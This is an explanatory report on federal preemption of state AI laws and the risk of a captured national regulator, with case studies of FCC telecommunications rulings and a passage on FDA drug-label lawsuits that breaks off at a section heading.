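# Federal preemption of state AI laws and the risk of a captured national regulator

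## How federal law displaces state law, and what regulatory capture means

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The federal government and the states legislate on many of the same subjects, and the Constitution's Supremacy Clause settles which prevails. It makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", which state judges must follow even when their own state's laws differ. Preemption shapes the rules for drugs, banking, air travel, securities, cars and tobacco. Since 2025 it has also been a leading dispute in American policy on artificial intelligence (AI), because Congress and the White House want to replace some or all state AI laws with federal rules. An early attempt, a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for several years, failed in the Senate in July 2025, and new proposals have followed.

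Critics of these proposals warn of regulatory capture. They expect oversight to end up in a single federal agency that the AI industry will, in time, steer. This prediction can be checked against the history of other fields where federal law has displaced state law, including telecommunications, drug labelling, car safety and mortgage lending. Checking it properly requires precise definitions of "preemption", which covers several different things, and "capture", which people use very loosely.

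### The kinds of preemption

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by the staff who do research for Congress, divides preemption into express and implied.

Express preemption is preemption that Congress writes into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop a state from enforcing its own guidelines for airfare advertisements. The Court reads "related to" broadly and "covering", the word in the federal railroad safety statute, more narrowly. Under the railroad statute, federal speed limits blocked a claim that a train had been going too fast, but federal rules on crossings did not block a claim that a crossing lacked adequate warning devices. Where Congress forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than"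 the federal ones, a state rule is preempted even if companies could easily obey both. Some of California's slaughterhouse rules were preempted this way. A state may usually keep a requirement that matches the federal one, and may let injured people sue for damages when a company violates it.

Implied preemption is preemption that courts infer. One kind, field preemption, applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for the states. Nuclear safety is such a field. A state law that enters an occupied field is preempted even if it supports the federal scheme, but the field may be narrow. The Supreme Court let California delay new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about waste storage, because the state's concern was the economics of power generation, not radiation.

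Courts infer conflict preemption in two situations. In the first, nobody could obey both the state and federal laws. The Supreme Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. In the second, people can obey both laws, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to do. The Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma because Congress had given the president flexible control over sanctions on that country. Obstacle preemption is the most disputed kind because judges must work out purposes that the statute may not state. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects it and Justice Neil Gorsuch has joined him, though theirs was still a minority view when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it in 2023.

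Federal law can also be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal statute on electronic money transfers, for instance, is a floor because it leaves in place any state law that protects consumers better. The Court has read some federal car-safety standards as both at once. This distinction is probably the most important one in preemption doctrine for the question of capture, because states can make up for a weak federal agency's rules only if those rules are a floor.

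Congress often adds a savings clause, a provision that lists the state laws or lawsuits a federal statute leaves standing. Under some of these clauses, the statute preempts nothing in a given category. Under others, a company that has met the federal standard may still be liable in state court. The federal boat safety act has a clause of the second kind, which helped persuade the Court to allow injury claims over boat safety. But a savings clause offers less protection than its wording suggests, because courts may still find implied preemption. The 1934 Communications Act, for example, has a clause that preserves existing remedies, yet the Court held that it did not protect state laws that conflict with the federal scheme.

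When it is unclear whether a federal law displaces state law, judges can apply the presumption against preemption. Since 1947 the Supreme Court has held that federal law does not override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The Court has applied the presumption unevenly, ignoring it in some cases and calling it a cornerstone in others. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply where a statute expressly preempts state law. Several federal appeals courts have followed that suggestion, but one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. Drafters of a federal AI law should therefore assume that judges will follow the text and will not necessarily resolve doubts in the states' favour.

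Congress is also limited in how it can preempt, because it may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to states. A preemption clause therefore has to confer a right or impose a duty on private parties. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, take this to mean that Congress must create a federal scheme if it wants to bar state laws. The requirement may be easy to meet, because the Court has accepted a right that comes close to a right to be left alone. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court found the airline clause acceptable because it gives airlines a federal right to conduct their business subject only to federal constraints.

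### Rules, enforcement and lawsuits

Preemption can take away a state's rules, its power to enforce, or its residents' right to sue. It can take away one of these and leave the others, and people who argue about "preempting the states" often mean different ones.

When Congress took over nutrition labelling, it displaced the states' own label rules but let state officials enforce the federal ones. In 2012, by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break a federal rule requiring foreign nationals to carry registration papers. The law added no new duty, but the ruling left only the federal government able to prosecute violations.

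Lawsuits are the third channel. A tort suit, in which an injured person claims damages, usually under state law, can survive even when federal law displaces state rules. Although the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, the Court upheld a jury's punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory whose employee had been contaminated with plutonium. Congress had provided no federal remedy for such injuries, and the justices found it hard to believe that it meant to leave victims without any remedy.

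In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) went the other way. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for two decades when he learned that he had non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and he sued its maker, Monsanto, for failing to warn him. The Court ruled against him, with Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissenting. The federal pesticide statute forbids state labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. Hjelmaas (2026) explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that this clause bars a claim over a missing cancer warning once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered the product and approved a label without one. The decisive step, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), was that the EPA's decision to register the product itself "constitutes a federal labeling requirement", which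 a jury's verdict cannot alter.

According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and some 65,000 suits were pending in state courts and another 4,000 in federal court. The pending suits that rest on a missing warning now face the same bar. The case struck down no state statute, but juries can no longer disagree with the EPA about warnings on pesticide labels, so much depends on whether the agency gets those decisions right.

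### What counts as capture

The modern idea of capture owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitutes for its product, or government help in fixing prices. It can often get them because voters cannot vote on each issue separately and must leave such choices to representatives with wide discretion. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though the idea is now associated with him. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

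Stigler thought one should infer a policy's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this reasoning because every regulation benefits somebody. They define capture as the process or result of regulation being turned, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry by that industry's own intent and action. It can happen when a law is written or when it is enforced.

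To prove capture, on their standard, one has to do all of the following:

- set out an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute and possibly refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry acted, on purpose, to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

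For Carpenter and Moss, showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or benefited from its decisions, does not prove capture. Their best example is an 1892 letter that writers on capture have quoted ever since. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the first federal railroad commission, since the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter shows only what one interested person predicted, not whether the commission did take the railroads' side. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by 1971 had not let a new trunk airline start in 33 years, does not quite meet their standard, because nobody has fully documented that the airlines' efforts caused its policy. They admit that this standard may lead them to miss real cases. That is a serious weakness,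 since an industry that influences an agency through private conversations leaves few documents behind. With a lower standard, though, researchers would find capture almost everywhere.

Capture can be strong or weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation or with a wholly new one in its place. Under weak capture, the regulation still does good, but less than it should. Moss and Carpenter express this as an inequality in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book. B is the regulation's benefits, K is its costs, C is what capture takes away, and η is the smallest net gain that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above η and strong once it drops below. If B is 100, K is 60 and η is zero, capture that takes away 10 is weak because a net gain of 30 remains, while capture that takes away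 50 is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer at most from weak capture.

This test compares a captured regulation with no regulation, but when federal law has displaced state law, the alternative was the states' rules and lawsuits. A weakly captured agency, though better than no regulation, could still leave people worse off than they would have been under state law.

Stigler worried about industries that obtain regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem today is corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They name preemption as one of its tools and cite federal bank regulators who overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. Cultural capture is subtler: officials come to see the world as the industry does and favour it in good faith. Carpenter and Moss hold claims of cultural capture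 to the same standard of proof as other claims of capture.

### What looks like capture and is not

Disagreeing with a decision that pleases an industry is not enough to show capture, because officials sometimes make such decisions because they honestly think them right. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers saw this as a favour to existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report that a close study of the episode found no evidence of improper pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

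Other agencies lack money, staff or knowledge. Regulators in a complicated field depend on companies for information, so the outcome may favour the companies even when officials are doing their best for the public. This deserves particular attention in AI, where companies hold so much of the knowledge. The remedy is also different, because an agency that cannot hire experts needs more funding, and new lobbying rules will do little to help it.

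Control by a president is the hardest to separate from capture. Moss and Carpenter describe a study which found that political appointees at the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration changed how regulators acted, beyond any effect the mining industry had. If voters elect a president who promises lighter rules and the appointees deliver them, Carpenter and Moss think the deregulation is less likely to meet their definition of capture, but they do not rule it out. They list campaign contributions and the movement of staff between government and industry among the routes to capture, so it matters whether a company helped to produce the president's policy or merely welcomed it.

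### From preemption to capture in four steps

The critics' argument about AI, set out in order, runs like this.

1. Federal law removes state power, whether over rules, enforcement or lawsuits.
2. Companies that once had to deal with fifty legislatures, fifty attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) and any number of juries can now concentrate their influence on one agency.
3. If the agency is lenient, the leniency goes unnoticed, because no state is running a stricter regime for comparison and no state investigation or lawsuit is bringing company documents to light.
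4. If somebody does notice, nobody else has the power to act.

A formal model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, whom Moss and Carpenter quote, supports the second step. It showed that splitting oversight among several regulators leaves each with only part of the information, which makes it costlier for a company to collude with them and gives each regulator less room to do favours. The political scientist Nolan McCarty objects that in a very complex industry the trouble may be ignorance more than collusion, and that dividing a small pool of expertise among many bodies would make each rely more heavily on the industry. Both arguments could be right, in different industries.

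The rest of the argument depends on facts that vary from case to case. Preemption is seldom total, so states usually keep some power. Leniency does not always stay hidden. Moss and Carpenter cite evidence that mine safety regulators become more aggressive after well-publicised disasters, which suggests that press coverage can partly substitute for a second regulator, though only after people have died. The claim that nobody else can act overlooks Congress and the federal courts, though Congress may not act quickly.

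### The case for a single regulator

The usual argument for preemption is that some markets are national. A large AI model is expensive to develop but relatively cheap to supply to each additional customer, and the same model is supplied in every state. Fu and Phillips-Robins see this as a reason for uniform rules on model development, though not on every use of AI. Smaller companies may also benefit. Haykel (2025) criticises the moratorium in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, but concedes that one set of rules would spare start-ups the cost of complying with many.

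A second argument is that when a state regulates how companies train AI models, it imposes costs on people who have no vote there. Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, made this argument to a House subcommittee. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from animals raised under certain conditions, despite the effect on farmers elsewhere. Frazier argues that case was different because the pork itself stayed the same, whereas a model trained to satisfy one state will differ from a model trained to satisfy another, and no laboratory can afford fifty training runs. This argument is strong against state laws that dictate how models are trained, but much weaker against laws that require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, since companies can do that without changing the model. Frazier would let each state regulate how AI is used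 within its borders.

Expertise is easier to build in one place. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility; few states could do either. A single AI agency may also be easier to watch, because national reporters are unlikely to follow fifty statehouses. Moss and Carpenter report that the press and consumer groups followed the public health agencies closely, and that those agencies kept some independence from the companies they regulate.

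The argument that critics of preemption answer least often is that an industry can capture a state too. Stigler's own test case was state law. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Stigler found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were long enough that trucks were less of a threat. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the trains. The correlations would not pass Carpenter and Moss's test, but the Texas and Louisiana rules are hard to explain in any other way. It is less certain that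 state legislatures are generally easier to influence than a federal agency. That is plausible for a small legislature with few staff, but a company would have to win over many legislatures to get what one federal ceiling provides.

A single regulator can also be too strict. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame the drug and nuclear regulators for slowing innovation far beyond what safety requires, so companies that hope preemption will bring light rules may be disappointed.

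### When Congress has preempted before

Fu and Phillips-Robins went through the past century's new technologies to see why Congress displaced state law, and found three main reasons.

Congress has most often overridden state laws to stop conflicting rules from breaking up a national industry, as it did with car emissions. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and the manufacturers, having failed to stop them, argued that California was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules, the manufacturers asked for a national standard. They could accept two standards but not more. In 1967 Congress overrode the states' rules but let California seek permission to keep its own.

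Congress has also acted to restrain a single outlier state. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and set a far weaker federal standard. Congress acted not only because Vermont was an outlier but also because experts broadly agreed that the food posed no added risk and about half the states had similar proposals pending.

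In other cases Congress wanted federal expertise, above all where national security was involved. Nuclear power and medicines are the main examples.

Congress has seldom preempted a whole policy area, and when it has displaced state rules, it has typically replaced them with a federal one. Preemption laws have tended to pass with votes from both parties, when companies feared the spread of state requirements more than any one federal requirement. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared patchwork of conflicting state AI laws had not yet appeared, and that the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of the most capable models.

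Their history explains why Congress preempts, but it explains less about how the federal agency behaved ten or twenty years later, when capture would show. The phrase "Congress supplied a replacement" also covers very different outcomes, from the strict nutrition labels that states could enforce to the weak standard that ended Vermont's law.

### Five questions for each case

Whether preemption led to capture in a given industry depends on the answers to five questions.

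1. What did federal law displace, and what replaced it? The answer should separate rules, enforcement and lawsuits, and should establish whether the federal standard was a floor or a ceiling.
2. What evidence is there of capture, and what else could explain the agency's conduct? Carpenter and Moss's standard applies here, along with the rival explanations: honest disagreement, thin resources and direction by a president.
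3. Who found the harm first? If it was usually the federal agency, leniency did not go unnoticed. If it was a state attorney general, a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer, the critics have a point.
4. What did the remaining state powers achieve? A power that survives on paper may be too narrow to use, or may turn out to be the one that mattered.
5. How did it end? Congress may have restored the states' powers, a court may have done so, the agency may have changed course by itself, or the harm may have run on until it became a crisis.

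## Telecommunications: the FCC and the states

American telephone companies have long answered to two sets of regulators. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and gave it authority over interstate communication, while the states kept authority over service within their borders. *Stepping In* (Linebaugh and Holmes, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, concludes that the FCC prevails when the two conflict, but only where it acts within the powers Congress gave it. The president appoints its five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president's party therefore usually holds three of the five seats, so when a decision pleases the industry, it is hard to tell whether the industry or the White House was responsible.

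### Wireless prices after 1993

In 1993 mobile phones were expensive, and most customers could choose between only two cellular companies because the FCC had licensed two in each area. That year, in section 332(c)(3) of the Communications Act (U.S. Code, *Title 47—Telecommunications*), Congress barred state and local governments from regulating wireless companies' rates or entry into the market, but left states free to regulate the "other terms and conditions" of service. According to *Cellco Partnership v. Mike Hatch* (2005), the clause grew out of a 1982 version that covered private mobile radio networks and left the states' power over companies serving the general public unchanged.

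A state could regain its power over rates by showing the FCC that the market was failing to protect customers. California, New York and several other states applied in 1994, and the FCC turned them all down.

Much then depended on the line between "rates" and "terms." Minnesota required carriers to get a customer's consent before changing a contract in a way that could raise the bill. In *Cellco* (2005) a federal appeals court struck this down as rate regulation, since a carrier could not raise its price until the customer agreed. In *NASUCA v. FCC* (2006) another appeals court sided with the states. The FCC had tried to stop them from regulating the separate charges that carriers list on their bills, but the court held that the way a bill presents a charge is a term of service. In 2000 the FCC had also confirmed, at a consumer group's request, that state courts could still award damages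 against carriers for deceptive conduct or breach of contract, provided that the award did not amount to setting a price.

State attorneys general used their remaining authority in 2004, when 32 of them reached a settlement with Cingular, Sprint and Verizon Wireless that required clearer advertising and let new customers cancel within two weeks without a penalty.

Prices per minute fell steeply in the decade after 1993, and the number of subscribers rose from about 16 million to more than 200 million by 2005. Preemption was not the only cause. The same act of Congress let the FCC auction radio spectrum, which brought new carriers into markets that had only had two, and technology was improving quickly. Still, this period shows that customers can do well without state price controls when competition replaces them. That competition has since weakened. The FCC approved T-Mobile's merger with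 Sprint by three votes to two, and its completion in 2020 left three national carriers. New York, California and other states had sued under federal antitrust law to stop the merger, but lost.

Of the telecommunications cases, this one is the most favourable to supporters of preemption. Congress took one specific power from the states, there was a plausible substitute for it, and the states kept their consumer protection laws and courts.

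### Net neutrality and the attempt to bar state rules

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike, whatever its source. A provider carries the traffic between its customers and every website, so it can block a service, slow it down (known as throttling) or sell faster delivery to companies.

The FCC's power over this conduct depends on how it classifies broadband. The Communications Act, as amended in 1996, distinguishes a "telecommunications service", which carries data without changing it, from an "information service", which lets people store, process or retrieve data. Title II of the Act makes providers of telecommunications services common carriers, which must deal with customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and gives the FCC wide powers over them. Information services fall under Title I, where the FCC has only "ancillary"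 authority, meaning that it can act only as needed to carry out its other duties.

For years the FCC treated broadband as an information service, and the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals twice blocked its attempts to enforce net neutrality on that basis, in 2010 and 2014. In 2015 the agency moved broadband into Title II and banned blocking, throttling and paid priority, and the court upheld the new rules. In 2018, with Ajit Pai as chairman, the FCC moved broadband back to Title I and repealed the bans, but still required providers to disclose such practices. It also declared that it was preempting any state or local rule that would restore what it had repealed. The repeal lowered providers' federal compliance costs, and the preemption would have spared them the cost of state rules.

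In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit left the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules standing but struck down the agency's blanket preemption of state rules. One of the three judges dissented on preemption.

1. An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The Supreme Court had held in 1986, in a dispute with Louisiana over how telephone companies should depreciate their equipment, that an agency can preempt state law only when it acts within those powers.
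2. Once broadband became an information service, the FCC had no power to impose net neutrality rules. It had acknowledged this in the 2018 order.
3. The preemption therefore needed another source, such as a clause letting the FCC displace state laws in a field that it does not regulate. Congress had written no such clause.
4. All that remained was the FCC's opinion that light regulation works best, and an agency's opinion is not law. If it were, any agency could expand its powers by announcing a policy.

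The industry's best reply was that a federal decision not to regulate can itself preempt state law, which is sometimes true. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that Washington State could not ban large oil tankers from Puget Sound, because the federal Secretary of Transportation had considered the matter and had not banned them. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, explained that the Secretary had the power to ban the tankers and chose not to use it, whereas the FCC had given up its power.

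Title II would have let the FCC do something close to what it wanted. It allows the agency to "forbear" from applying a requirement that it finds unnecessary, and the states may not then enforce that requirement either. But broadband would have had to stay under Title II, where a later chairman could have reversed the decision and regulated. The FCC instead tried to give up its authority over broadband and still restrain the states, though it needed that authority to restrain them.

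Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented, thought this lopsided. As Linebaugh and Holmes summarise his objection, the majority's view let the FCC secure a national policy only by choosing to regulate. He also expected the strictest state's rule to prevail, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Other judges have been more sympathetic to his side. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament over Broadband Internet Access Services* cites Eighth Circuit rulings from 2007 and 2018 that state regulation of an information service, in both cases internet telephony, conflicted with a federal policy of nonregulation. The *Mozilla* majority allowed that a particular state law might still conflict with the 2018 order. The principle that a federal policy of nonregulation can preempt state law is therefore well supported in several appeals courts, but the Supreme Court has not settled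 how it applies to broadband.

### What the states did with the freedom

In 2018, without waiting for the courts, California enacted SB 822, which essentially copied the FCC's 2015 rules and applied them to broadband service for customers in the state. The providers' trade associations and the Justice Department both sued, but the department dropped out after the 2020 election. In *ACA Connects* the Ninth Circuit followed *Mozilla* and refused to block the law. The companies also cited a provision that bars the FCC from treating information services as common carriers, but the judges found that it limits only the FCC. Washington and Oregon also have net neutrality laws, and the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) notes that the ruling binds federal courts there.

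Williams's worry had some basis. In 2021 AT&T stopped letting companies pay to exempt their services from customers' data limits. The California law forbids the practice, but AT&T ended it nationwide because, it said, the internet does not stop at state borders. This supports the argument that a large state can make policy for people who have no vote there. It also shows that one state's rule can protect customers across the country after a federal agency has withdrawn.

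New York's Affordable Broadband Act of 2021 went further than the FCC ever had. It requires providers to offer low-income households a basic service for no more than $15 a month, or a faster one for no more than $20. The law allows periodic price increases, and the state can exempt small providers that could not afford to comply. The state's comptroller had found that one in three low-income households had no broadband subscription. The Second Circuit upheld the law over a dissent in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024), again because an agency cannot keep states out of an area it has no power to regulate. AT&T responded by withdrawing its wireless home internet service from New York. In this respect the repeal left providers worse off, because the net neutrality rules they had fought did not cap their prices.

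Under President Biden the FCC restored the federal net neutrality rules in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit set them aside in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). Courts had upheld both the 2015 rules and the 2018 repeal because judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit decided for itself which reading was best and concluded that broadband is an information service. Law360's *In re MCP No. 185* reports that the full court declined to rehear the case and that the public interest groups defending the rules decided not to seek Supreme Court review. State net neutrality laws stayed in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

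The 2025 ruling also makes it harder for the FCC to preempt state laws. In 2018 the agency gave up its authority by choice and could take it back, but under the ruling it lacks that authority unless Congress or the Supreme Court says otherwise. The advocacy group Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* uses this reasoning to argue that the FCC's inquiry into state AI laws has no legal basis.

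### City broadband and the states that limited it

In the dispute over city-owned broadband, the FCC wanted more competition and the states restricted it. The facts come mainly from the Sixth Circuit (2016), in a case Tennessee and North Carolina brought against the FCC.

Chattanooga, Tennessee, owns its electric utility, which built a fibre network and in 2010 became the first American provider to offer all its customers a gigabit connection. Comcast, which had been raising its prices there sharply, stopped and then cut them. Comcast and AT&T also greatly increased their speeds. Communities just outside the utility's territory, some with poor internet service or none, repeatedly asked to join the network. A 1999 state law prevented this by letting a city utility sell internet service only within its electric service area.

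North Carolina's law was stricter. The small city of Wilson had built its own network after residents and businesses asked for one, and Time Warner Cable held its prices steady there while raising them in places without such competition. The company lobbied for a bill to restrict city networks, which the legislature passed in 2011 as a jobs measure "Regulating Local Government Competition with Private Business". The law confined city networks to city limits and required cities to count a private company's costs when setting their prices. Cities also had to hold public hearings and a special election first, which the FCC calculated could take about 27 months. Wilson's existing service was exempt only as long as the city did not expand beyond its limits.

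Both cities asked the FCC for help, and in 2015 it preempted most of the restrictions. The vote was three to two along party lines, according to Wiley Rein (2016), the law firm that represented Tennessee. The FCC relied on section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which directs it to encourage broadband by removing "barriers to infrastructure investment".

Section 253 of the same 1996 law more directly restricts states that protect incumbents. It bars state and local requirements that prohibit "any entity" from offering a telecommunications service, and it requires the FCC to preempt them. Local governments keep control of their streets and may charge companies fairly for using them. Missouri cities asked the FCC to use this section to preempt a state ban on municipal telecommunications. The FCC refused, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in 2004, reasoning that states create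 their cities and that federal law does not interfere with a state's control of them unless Congress says so unmistakably.

In 2015 the FCC tried to get around that decision by saying it would respect a state's choice to keep its cities out of broadband altogether, but could preempt state rules on how cities compete once they are in. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument. No federal rule required Chattanooga or Wilson to expand, so the FCC's order only moved a decision from the state to the city. That needed a clear statement from Congress, which section 706 did not contain. The court did not dispute the FCC's account of the benefits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Reverses FCC’s Preemption of State Law* (2016) quotes it as writing, "We do not question the public benefits". Tom Wheeler, then the FCC's chairman, responded by offering to testify for state bills that would lift such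 bans, according to Kelley Drye's *Sixth Circuit Reverses FCC’s Preemption of State Laws on Municipal Broadband*.

The evidence does not establish that the state laws resulted from capture. Their supporters said that city networks often fail at taxpayers' expense and compete unfairly, and a legislator could honestly believe this, though the FCC examined these claims and rejected them. Even so, North Carolina meets more of Carpenter and Moss's standard than most examples do. The incumbent campaigned for the law, the law protected it from a competitor that had been holding down its prices, and residents who wanted the competitor's service could not get it. This case is a problem for the view that states will correct a lenient federal agency.

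### Was the FCC captured?

The best-known argument that the FCC is captured is *Captured Agency* (2015) by the journalist Norm Alster, which Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics published. Alster argues that the wireless and cable industries dominate the FCC through lobbying, easy access to officials and the prospect of industry jobs.

Several FCC commissioners have worked for the industries they regulated, either before or after their time at the agency. Before Wheeler became chairman in 2013, he had run the main trade associations of both the cable and the wireless industries. Michael Powell, chairman until 2005, later headed the cable association. Meredith Attwell Baker voted to approve Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal in January 2011, announced a few months later that she was leaving to lobby for the merged company, and later led the wireless association, CTIA. Pai, a former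 Verizon lawyer, took over CTIA in 2025. CTIA was among the groups that sued to stop both the California and the New York laws.

It is less clear what these careers prove. Baker's move looks like a reward, but no evidence has emerged that the job influenced her vote. Wheeler's record is harder to square with the capture theory. His background suggested he would favour the industry, yet under his chairmanship the FCC put broadband under Title II, which providers fought all the way to the Supreme Court, and tried to free city networks from state limits.

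There is better evidence of lobbying. In 2021 the New York attorney general's office reported in *Fake Comments* that the broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that put more than 8.5 million fake comments into the FCC's 2017 proceeding on repealing its 2015 net neutrality rules. This shows the intent and effort that Carpenter and Moss require, but not that the campaign affected the decision. Pai had voted against the rules long before the campaign began, and a college student had submitted 7.7 million fake comments on the other side.

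Alster's sharpest complaint is about radio emissions, where preemption is part of the problem. Under section 332(c)(7), a town may not refuse an antenna because of its emissions if the antenna meets the FCC's limits, so no other regulator can apply a stricter one. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to explain properly why it had kept its limits, which date from 1996, because it had not dealt with evidence about effects other than cancer. But the judges did not find the limits unsafe, and the Food and Drug Administration has not found that emissions within them cause health problems. The FCC was careless about criticism, but the episode does not show that the public was harmed.

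Some lower-profile decisions fit the capture theory better. In 2018 the FCC used sections 253 and 332(c)(7) to limit what cities may charge for attaching small 5G antennas to street furniture and to set deadlines for approving them. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of this. Carriers saved money, although faster 5G was also a widely shared public goal. In *Mozilla* the judges found that the 2018 reclassification had removed the federal right of broadband-only companies, often new competitors, to attach cables to utility poles. State and local governments had warned the FCC about this, but the agency gave contradictory answers, and the court sent the issue back to it. Haste could explain the mistake, but the mistake favoured the established companies.

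Party control explains the FCC's net neutrality decisions far better than control by the providers does. The commissioners split three to two along party lines in 2015, 2017 and 2024. As the Sixth Circuit recounted in its 2025 opinion, the FCC under Trump undid the order it had issued under Obama, and the FCC under Biden then undid the Trump order. An agency that the providers controlled would not have put them under Title II twice. The two sides also switched positions on state power. In 2015 Pai objected that the FCC could not preempt the Tennessee and North Carolina laws without a clear statement from Congress. Three years later, with Pai as chairman, the FCC tried to preempt every state net neutrality law without such a statement.

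Party does not explain everything. The FCC under Clinton also classified internet access as an information service, so for years this was not a partisan question. The commissioners' votes also don't show whether companies had already shaped their party's policy. Still, the available evidence suggests the FCC is a politically controlled agency that the industry sometimes influences. If there is capture, it is weak and most plausible in technical matters that few voters follow.

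### Answers to the five questions

1. **What federal law displaced.** Congress displaced state control of wireless rates and market entry, and competition largely took its place. The FCC tried to displace state net neutrality rules and offered little more than disclosure in return, but the courts stopped it. They also stopped it from displacing state limits on city broadband.
2. **Evidence of capture.** There is plenty of evidence of motive and effort, and little that the industry's efforts caused the FCC's main decisions. Party control is the better explanation for net neutrality. The clearest sign of industry influence on a law comes from North Carolina.
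3. **Who found the harm.** Nobody did so consistently. The FCC itself acted in 2005 against Madison River, a provider that had blocked services competing with its own. It was press coverage that made Comcast's interference with file-sharing a national issue in 2007. A state attorney general exposed the fake comments.
4. **What the remaining state powers achieved.** They achieved a good deal. Besides the 2004 wireless settlement, New York sued Charter over the internet speeds it advertised and obtained a settlement worth about $174 million in 2018. California's law changed a national company's practice.
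5. **How it ended.** Wireless rates remain a federal matter. The states now have the only net neutrality rules, because the courts would not let an agency preempt what it could not regulate. The Sixth Circuit left the limits on city networks to the state legislatures, and a few of those, including Washington's in 2021 and Colorado's in 2023, have since loosened their own.

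## Drug labels: the FDA and injury lawsuits

In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that its decisions displaced state law, although Congress had not given it that power. The FCC would make much the same claim twelve years later. Patients harmed by a medicine can sue the manufacturer under state law for failing to warn of the danger, and the FDA argued that its approval of a label should defeat such lawsuits.

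The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2009 in a case about a brand-name drug. In 2011 it barred nearly identical suits over generic drugs, for a reason that has little to do with safety.

### How drug labels change

A drug's label includes the prescribing information for doctors as well as the text on the package. The company drafts it, and the FDA approves the exact wording along with the drug. A 1962 law requires the company to prove that the drug is safe and effective when used as the label directs. The law also contains a savings clause, under which it overrides state law only where the two are in "direct and positive conflict."

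A company that wants to change an approved drug label must usually apply to the FDA and wait for approval. Most of the later cases depended on an exception, the "changes being effected" regulation, which allows a company to add or strengthen a warning as soon as it submits its application. The FDA then reviews the change and can reject it. Since 2008, a company has needed newly acquired information to use this exception, but a new analysis of old data counts.

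Until 2007 the FDA could only ask a company to change a drug's label, or threaten to withdraw its approval of the drug. When Congress gave the agency the power to order changes, it left companies responsible for keeping their labels up to date.

### The 2006 statement and *Wyeth v. Levine*

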